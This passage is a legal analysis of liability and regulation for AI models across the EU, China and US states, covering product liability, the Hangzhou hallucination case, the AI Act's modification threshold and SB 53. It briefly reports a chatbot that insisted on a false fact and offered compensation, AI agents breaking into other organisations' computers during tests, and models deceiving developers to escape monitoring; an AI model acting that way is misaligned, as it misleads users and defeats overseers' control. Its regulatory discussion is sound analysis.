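A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or its role in the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. Under recital 48, machine learning can be a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI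 system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

These rules do not remove the problem of deciding whose defect it was. Suppose an expert puts the same 1,000 medical questions to a base model and to its fine-tuned version. The base model gives dangerous advice 6 times and the fine-tuned version 60 times. If fine-tuning only added errors, the share that would have occurred anyway is:

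6 ÷ 60 = 0.1, or one in ten

The claimant would have good evidence against the company that fine-tuned the model but poor evidence that the original weights caused this injury. The expert's comparison matters less if the claimant sues only the app's maker, because a manufacturer is liable for defects in its product's components as well as its own mistakes.

### Which harms count

Compensation covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that a person does not use professionally. Claimants can receive money for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Januschewsky notes that people will no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage. Member states must also abolish ceilings on a manufacturer's liability, such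 as the 85 million euro limit in Germany's old law for injuries from the same defect.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, or breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. A person whose AI agent makes a disastrous investment cannot claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the position of a company that sells an agent under its own brand, which is liable without fault if the agent injures someone. A job applicant rejected by a biased model must rely on other laws. A business whose files an agent deletes must do the same, because the directive covers only harm to natural persons.

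Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to sue ends ten years after the first supply, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Claimants can use these rules only in a country whose legislature has put them into force.

### National laws and the European deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many were slow to act. Hungary finished in December 2025. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, according to Januschewsky, consultation on a ministry draft ended on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Faegre Drinker's June survey, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), found no significant public progress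 in 13 countries, including France, Spain and Poland.

If a member state is late in putting Directive 2024/2853 into national law, an injured person there could not sue a software company directly under it, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allowed. If that was not enough, the claimant might be able to sue the government for failing to put the directive into national law in time.

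National laws also differ, although the directive generally forbids stricter or milder rules. Faegre Drinker reports that Finland decided not to allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany kept it except for genetic engineering. Drafts in Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulties that trigger the last presumption, which may make it easier for claimants to use. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect in Germany to become clear only with the first judgments.

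### Which country's law applies

When the parties are in different countries, the court must first find out which country's law governs the claim. In most of the EU, the Rome II Regulation of 2007 answers this for injuries that do not arise from a contract. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law normally applies. Otherwise, the court tries three possibilities in order:

1. The law of the country where the injured person lived when the damage occurred, if the product was marketed there.
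2. The law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was marketed there.
3. The law of the country where the damage occurred, if it was marketed there.

A defendant who could not reasonably have foreseen sales of the product, or of one like it, in the chosen country can insist on the law of its own country instead. A company that sells an app to German users cannot use this exception. A laboratory that has posted weights for the whole world would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen their use in Germany. It could argue instead that only the app, not the weights, was marketed there. Courts have rarely had to decide what counts as marketing a free file. If the laboratory succeeded, the judge might have to apply the law of an American state.

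A company cannot avoid Rome II by writing its home law into a consumer's terms of use, because only parties acting commercially can agree in advance on the law for such claims. Several countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, apply a 1973 international convention instead of the Rome II product rule. Neither instrument helps with enforcement, so someone who wins in Berlin against a company with assets only in Singapore or the United States still needs a court there to recognise the judgment.

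### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive leaves out many harms and many defendants, such as a bank that uses a model to reject loans. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over carelessness in such cases. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main features, including lighter evidence requirements, court orders for evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The proposal would not have introduced strict liability.

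In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, attributed the decision to industry lobbying, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. On 3 December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Bertuzzi (2025), *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's ordinary tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

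The dispute returned in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The Commission's representative, Jozef Síkela, told Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to support the proposal, and that the AI Act and the new product rules already covered certain aspects of liability (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). In an interview, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, answered this kind of argument by saying that fines punish companies without compensating victims. He seems right about fines. A person who lost money through a careless company's model gets nothing from a fine paid to a regulator, and the product rules do not cover that loss either.

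Some critics want to go further than the old proposal. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament found neither directive sufficient and recommended a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Such a regime could hold a company liable for operating a dangerous system it did not make, which product liability usually cannot do.

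### Industry's objections

Opponents of new rules object that European developers are already falling behind American and Chinese ones. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of Parliament, argued in the October debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak replied that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk", not innovation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison is persuasive for physical injuries but less so for a general-purpose model, because its makers know far less than a charger company about what customers will do with their product.

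The European Justice Forum, a Brussels organisation that represents business interests, considers terms in the Product Liability Directive such as "excessive difficulties" too vague and wants the Commission to issue guidance, according to Faegre Drinker. Participants at a meeting in Brussels in March 2026 warned that diverging national laws could split the single market and increase litigation. Claimants may also be able to sue in whichever country favours them most.

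Member states must publish higher courts' final judgments, and the Commission will collect them in a public database, which should make the vague terms clearer over time. A company can defeat a presumption with good records of how it trained and tested its model. This is easier for a large laboratory than for a five-person firm that downloaded a model and knows little about its training. Such a firm could buy insurance or choose a supplier that agrees to share the cost, and some firms will probably decide that a medical app is not worth the risk.

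In the example, the injured user can sue Firm F under German law as the manufacturer of the app, if F launched it after 8 December 2026. Lab L could also be liable as a component maker, if the flaw was already in M when L published it and the court treats the publication as part of L's API business. Unless F has a representative or importer in the EU, the user may win in Germany but have to collect the damages in Singapore or the United States.

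## The Hangzhou ruling: generative AI as a service in China

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, held that a generative AI app is a service and not a product, the opposite of the EU's answer. Its provider is therefore liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. The case was widely reported in January 2026 as China's first over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. The court based this classification on a 2023 regulation that applies only to services offered to the public in China.

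### The invented campus

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university does not have. When Liang objected, the app insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. It admitted the mistake only after he gave it information from the university's website, then suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan for the missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the facts, according to the Chinese newspaper report *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026).

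The court first decided that the offer of compensation was not binding. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a binding promise. The company had not used the model to express its own intention, and a user could not reasonably rely on a promise that a model had generated at random. A business that uses a chatbot to explain its own refund terms is in a weaker position. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's explanation of refund terms.

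### Why the court chose the service label

China's Civil Code makes producers strictly liable for defective products but requires proof of fault for most other harm. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale.

The judges started from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, the 2023 regulation, which calls generative AI a service. Song and Wu list four further considerations:

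1. A chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
2. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense.
3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will write.
4. Strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The third point is easy to illustrate. Suppose an app gives 10 million answers a day and a reviewer can check one a minute for eight hours:

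10,000,000 ÷ 480 ≈ 20,800 reviewers

The starting point is less convincing, because the regulators who drafted the Measures were regulating content, not deciding who should compensate an injured person. Their draft of April 2023 referred to companies that develop or use generative AI "products" to serve the public, while the final text refers only to services, as a comparison by the Chinese law firm Han Kun shows. The change narrowed the scope of the regulation, and nothing suggests that the regulators had liability in mind.

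### What care the provider owed

Under a fault rule, a court has to say what a careful provider would have done. The judges named three duties and expected them to change as the technology develops.

The first duty is to screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University quoted by Song and Wu, describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider whose model generates banned content is at fault. The second is to tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning when the stakes are high. The third is to use common industry methods for improving accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model consults outside documents before it answers.

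The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and it used retrieval. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a summary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the judges also counted the model's national security filing in the company's favour. They added that providers of health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards.

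Liang would probably have lost under a strict rule too. Chinese product liability requires proof of damage and its cause, and he could not prove any loss or that the false answer had affected his application. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai compares his case with others, including that of Mark Walters, a US radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of the company's warnings and because Walters had suffered no damage. Classifying generative AI as a service matters most when the claimant has a real injury, and the Hangzhou court did not have to decide such a case.

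### Later cases and the Supreme People's Court

Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, but it does not bind other Chinese courts. The US law firm Covington (2026) found two approaches in Chinese infringement cases involving generative AI. Some judges held the provider liable regardless of how much control it had over the output, and considered control only when setting damages. Others first asked whether the provider was at fault.

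A Nanjing court also looked at the provider's duties but reached a different result from the Hangzhou court. A man searched for his own name on a search platform, and its AI answer displayed his photograph and said he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. He complained by email without success, then sued. The court ordered the operator to apologise in writing, reasoning that it had produced and published the answer and so owed a higher duty to check it (CFi.CN's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026)). The two rulings are compatible because the Nanjing answer damaged a real person's reputation and the operator had received a complaint.

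On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article Opinion to guide courts nationwide in AI disputes. Liability is based on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, according to the court's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). A provider is liable for generated content that violates someone's reputation or privacy if it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. A company that runs the model can comply with such a notice, but a developer that has only published the weights cannot.

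The Opinion has a separate rule for AI products and defines both the products and their defects (Supreme People's Court). Courts are to apply a harsher standard to AI in physical form, such as robots (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The same weights could therefore be part of a service in a chatbot and part of a product in a robot.

### Who has duties under the 2023 Measures

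The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, take steps to improve accuracy, and stop and report illegal output. They must also keep banned content out of the answers, including pornography, violence and incitement to overthrow the political system. A service able to influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

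China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that regulators had accepted filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and functions ran directly on models that already had a filing, for example over an API, and only had to register with a local office. Every app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so an injured user can find out whose model it uses.

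The Measures do not apply to developers that do not serve the Chinese public. Han Kun (2023) explains that this leaves out research and internal use, so a laboratory may train a model, or a factory may run one for its own staff, without these duties. It is less clear whether the Measures apply to publishing weights. They cover services that provide generated content, and a weights file generates nothing until somebody runs it, so a developer that only posts the file seems to be outside them. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024) criticises the focus on public-facing services for leaving out the rest of the supply chain.

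Chinese criminal courts have also focused on the company closest to the user. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. The app ran on another company's model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that the court focused on what the developers had done with that model, including changing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and safety settings.

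A company that helps users modify models can also be liable. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes cases in which users uploaded pictures to a platform and trained models there that drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The courts held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement.

### Chinese weights abroad

When someone in Brazil downloads R1 and offers it to Brazilian users, the Measures impose no duties on that person and do not require DeepSeek to supervise the Brazilian service. The filing, the complaint procedures and the duty to stop illegal output apply only to the service in China. The downloaded model still retains the effects of its training, including R1's avoidance of politically sensitive subjects, which Perplexity had to train out.

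China's export controls apply to activity that the Measures don't cover. Rules that the government proposed in October 2026 would cover transferring a model abroad but not foreign access through an API, website or app, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Under the Supreme People's Court's Opinion, someone who publishes code modules free as open source and has disclosed their functions and security risks may also escape liability. The rule is in the part of the Opinion on intellectual property, so it may not extend to injuries. It is unclear whether model weights count as code modules. A foreign judge would consider the rule only if Chinese law governed the claim.

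Some developers are limiting what they publish. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public release of its M4 model and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek adopted a policy with stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models. These limits also protect people outside China because they apply before release, but the companies can change them. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the government has not decided how to balance openness against control.

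### Italy's action against DeepSeek

Importing countries face the same division. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek app what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they trained their models. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

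The Garante did not need to decide whether DeepSeek was providing a good or a service, because the General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that offer either to people in the EU, even free of charge. The Garante's power depended on a continuing relationship in which Italians typed in personal information and a company in China stored it.

R1's weights remained on Hugging Face throughout, so an Italian company could download them and run the model on its own servers without sending anything to DeepSeek. The company would then be responsible for its users' data. The order stopped one flow of data to China but did not change the model's answers. Data protection law might still apply to a weights file in some cases. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous,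 because someone may be able to extract the data from it.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an inquiry in June 2025 into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. The Hangzhou judges had recognized almost the same duty to warn users. In both countries the duty falls on whoever runs the app, so an Italian company that puts R1 in its own app has to write its own warnings.

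### Whether fault is enough

Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division, defends the service label in comments published with Song and Wu's report. A traditional product has a fixed form, known functions and a stable range of risks, whereas a chatbot composes each answer for one user and may never repeat it. Xiao also argues that heavy liability early on could deter innovation, and that judges can raise the standard of care as the technology improves. Xu (2025), in the Chinese law article *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that a false statement in a one-to-one conversation usually reaches few people, so the harm is often small and damages should be low.

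These arguments are more convincing for a wrong answer about a campus than for a wrong drug dose. Even though a model's output varies, a tester can inspect it by asking many questions and counting the bad answers. Chinese regulators already use this method. Official security requirements published in February 2024 told providers to test at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. Those tests check for banned content, not accuracy, but a similar test could measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

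The main difficulty is proof, since only the provider can examine the system. The Supreme People's Court has recognised this problem in copyright cases. Once the owner shows that the AI generated something substantially similar to the protected work, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and process, because outsiders cannot obtain it (Liu (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). The industry standard may also be low, and a provider that matches it will usually have taken enough care even if every company omits the same precaution.

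If the injured user in the example lived in China and Firm F offered its app there, F would need its own filing, because Lab L's model M has none. The user would have to prove that F was careless, for example that it omitted a warning or skipped medical tests, whereas in Germany a defect would be enough. L would have no duties under the Measures if it only published M's weights, and the user would need separate evidence of L's carelessness to hold it liable.

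A court could reduce the user's burden without calling the app a product, by presuming fault and letting the provider disprove it. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, argues for this when a company that processes personal data generates false information about someone. Chinese law already presumes fault in that field. Extending the presumption to physical injuries would probably take legislation, since the Supreme People's Court allows a presumption of fault only where a statute provides for one. The presumption would help the user more against F, which has the logs and test results, than against L.

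## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: duties for whoever trained or modified the model

Liability rules, whether strict or based on fault, compensate people after an injury. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties earlier, when a company trains or releases a model. Neither law has to decide whether weights are goods, a service or a product, because the AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model and SB 53 puts them on the "frontier developer". The hard cases involve people who modify a model that someone else trained.

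### Models and systems

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that contain them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. In the example, M is a model, and Firm F's app, with its screens, instructions and filters, is a system. The provider of either is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge.

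In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion weights, which is small by current standards. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much computation its training took. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

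### API, download and app

Under the AI Act, a model can be placed on the market through either a download or an API, whether or not the two fall under the same trade treaty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a model that a company uses only internally can also count as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. Someone who uploads a model to another company's hosting site is the provider, and the host is not.

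Suppose Lab L had never published M and had sold a copy only to F in Singapore. If F then built M into an app for German users, the Commission would generally still treat L as the model's provider. But if L had clearly excluded use in the EU, F would become the provider of both the model and the app. Some developers already exclude the EU, as Tencent does in its licences for several Hunyuan models. Such a clause can move the duties from the company that trained the model to one that knows little about the training and may be unable to fulfil them.

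### What a model's provider must do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there.

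The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to the EU market or the public from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk.

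These providers must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this, and companies that do not sign it must tell the European Commission how they intend to comply. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control over a model, among other risks. The AI Act therefore covers misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, which the US export controls on weights did not.

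Under the Code, a developer must protect a model's weights against theft until they are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them. The Code also exempts a closed model from this duty if it is less capable than some published model, as the former US export entry did. The other duties continue after publication, although a developer that cannot see how people use its model will find it harder to track incidents.

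### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and do not have to appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

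The MIT licence meets these conditions. Meta's Llama licence does not, because the Commission rejects licences that require companies above a certain number of users to pay or seek separate permission. A provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by offering it only on a platform that charges for access. The provider can still sell optional extras, such as support or an advanced version, as long as the basic model remains free. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions in a licence, so a developer could forbid use in weapons without losing the exemption.

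No model with systemic risk qualifies for the exemption, whatever its licence. Lab L trained M with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, so L has the full set of duties, including appointing a representative in the EU. This might help the injured user, because the new product liability rules allow claims against a manufacturer's authorised representative.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission generally assumes this when the modification takes more than one third of the computation that went into the original. For M:

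3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

F's fine-tuning took 2 × 10^24 operations, about 7 percent as many as the original training. F would have needed to use five times as many to become a provider of the model. F is still the provider of its own app, so the rules for AI systems apply to it.

Companies often do not know how much computation went into a model they downloaded. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other. F would stay below the first threshold, but the same fine-tuning on a smaller model of unknown origin would have exceeded the second sixty times over. F's duties could therefore depend on whether the original developer published how much computation it used.

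A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and any new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

The guidelines do not settle whether small modifications are counted together. If F updated its app's model four times, using 3 × 10^24 operations each time, no single update would exceed the threshold, but their total of 1.2 × 10^25 would. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. There is also no clear answer when several companies each modify the model a little before passing it on.

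### Small modifications with large effects

The rule works badly for changes that take little computation but greatly alter a model's behaviour. The threshold for M is about 17 million times the computation estimated earlier for the fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment.

The Commission has some room to act in such cases, because the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and computation is only an indicator of that. Removing the safeguards from a model that could help with a biological attack would arguably change its systemic risk. But the Commission has told companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", by which it means crossing the one-third compute threshold. A company that relied on that statement would have a good argument against a fine.

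There are practical reasons for a high threshold. A clinic that adapts a model to its own paperwork could not do the work of a laboratory's safety department, and someone who removes safeguards to commit crimes will not file documentation. A better rule would require anyone who publishes a modified model to repeat a standard set of safety tests and compare the results with the original's. The tests would cost little compared with a large training run and would directly measure how the modification changed the model.

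When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who answers for the modified model. Orrick infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. The firm sees a possible exception, based on the EU's general guide to product rules, if the modifier markets the model under its own name. Most published derivatives have new names, so a broad reading of that exception would make nearly everyone who shares one a provider, which is unlikely to be what the Commission intended.

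The original provider would also have to keep its documentation up to date without any right to information from modifiers. Orrick suggests requiring customers to report their changes, accept audits and pay for fines they cause. A developer of open-weight models could lose the open-source exemption by adding such terms. L has no exemption to lose, so it could add them to M's licence, but it would have trouble enforcing them against someone who got the file from a third party.

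### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began, including DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and restrict access to the market, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

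The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems with its provider. F could use it if L's documentation left out a known weakness. The Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people for a large workload, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

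On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that offers only API access can obey such an order by cutting off its European customers' access. L could take M off the hosting site, but F's copy in Singapore would keep working. A national authority would then have to act against F's app.

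The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, left the main duties of model providers and the 10^25 threshold in place. Its main delay is to the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. If F's app counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, F has until 2 August 2028 to meet these requirements. Until then, F mostly has lighter duties under the Act, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI.

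The amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider made the underlying model (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The AI Office would supervise an app that L built on M, but a German authority would normally supervise F's app.

The Omnibus also banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider must have reasonable safeguards if users could produce such images without significant technical modification. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must make corrections that are reasonable for its method of release, and the European Union gives open-source release as an example. Basing each company's duty on what it can still do could work for other harms too.

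### SB 53: who is a frontier developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure for systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and other material modifications. A model can therefore cross the line after its first release. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 for an update:

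(7 + 2 + 1.5) × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26

The update makes it a frontier model. M, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would need more than twice that many additional operations to become one.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computation is therefore probably not a frontier developer, because somebody else did most of the training. Unlike the EU's rule, SB 53 counts only the modifier's own computation, without comparing the size of the modification with the original.

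SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, a category that depends on revenue as well as the model, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue of more than $500 million. A small laboratory funded by investors could therefore train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties.

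### Duties on release and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year (ZwillGen (2025)).

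SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An advice app that injures one person is far outside this definition.

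SB 53 is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight, and the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. These duties make sense because companies tend to use their strongest models internally before selling them.

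California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025)) of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, one such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue, so publicity may deter it more than the penalty. Injured people cannot sue under SB 53.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

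In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a "kill switch" and outside audits among the provisions SB 53 left out. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models and certain derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters.

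Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the result would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer would still have had to take care over it. The drafters thus settled the question that the European guidelines leave open. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what strangers did with their files. The bill partly met this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives they still controlled.

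Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models but mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have covered some models made by distillation from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million, so a company could not have avoided the law simply by training a smaller copy. SB 53 has no such rule. The June text was narrower than SB 53 in that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in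 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

These laws depend on counting the computing operations used to train a model, and critics doubt that this count measures danger. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper by the language model developer Cohere, warns that developers might try to stay under the threshold instead of reducing risks, and that regulators might examine large harmless models while ignoring smaller dangerous ones.

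DeepSeek supports the second point. V3, the base of R1, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This amount of training compute is a third of the European threshold and about 3 percent of California's, yet DeepSeek presented R1 as equal to OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but California has no similar power under SB 53.

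Cohere also complains that it is unclear how to count compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, even for steps that were not strictly necessary, to close loopholes. The AI Act comes fairly close to this, since recital 111 includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 does not mention such data. If a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 5 × 10^24 to generate examples for it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the European threshold, but the training alone would be well under it.

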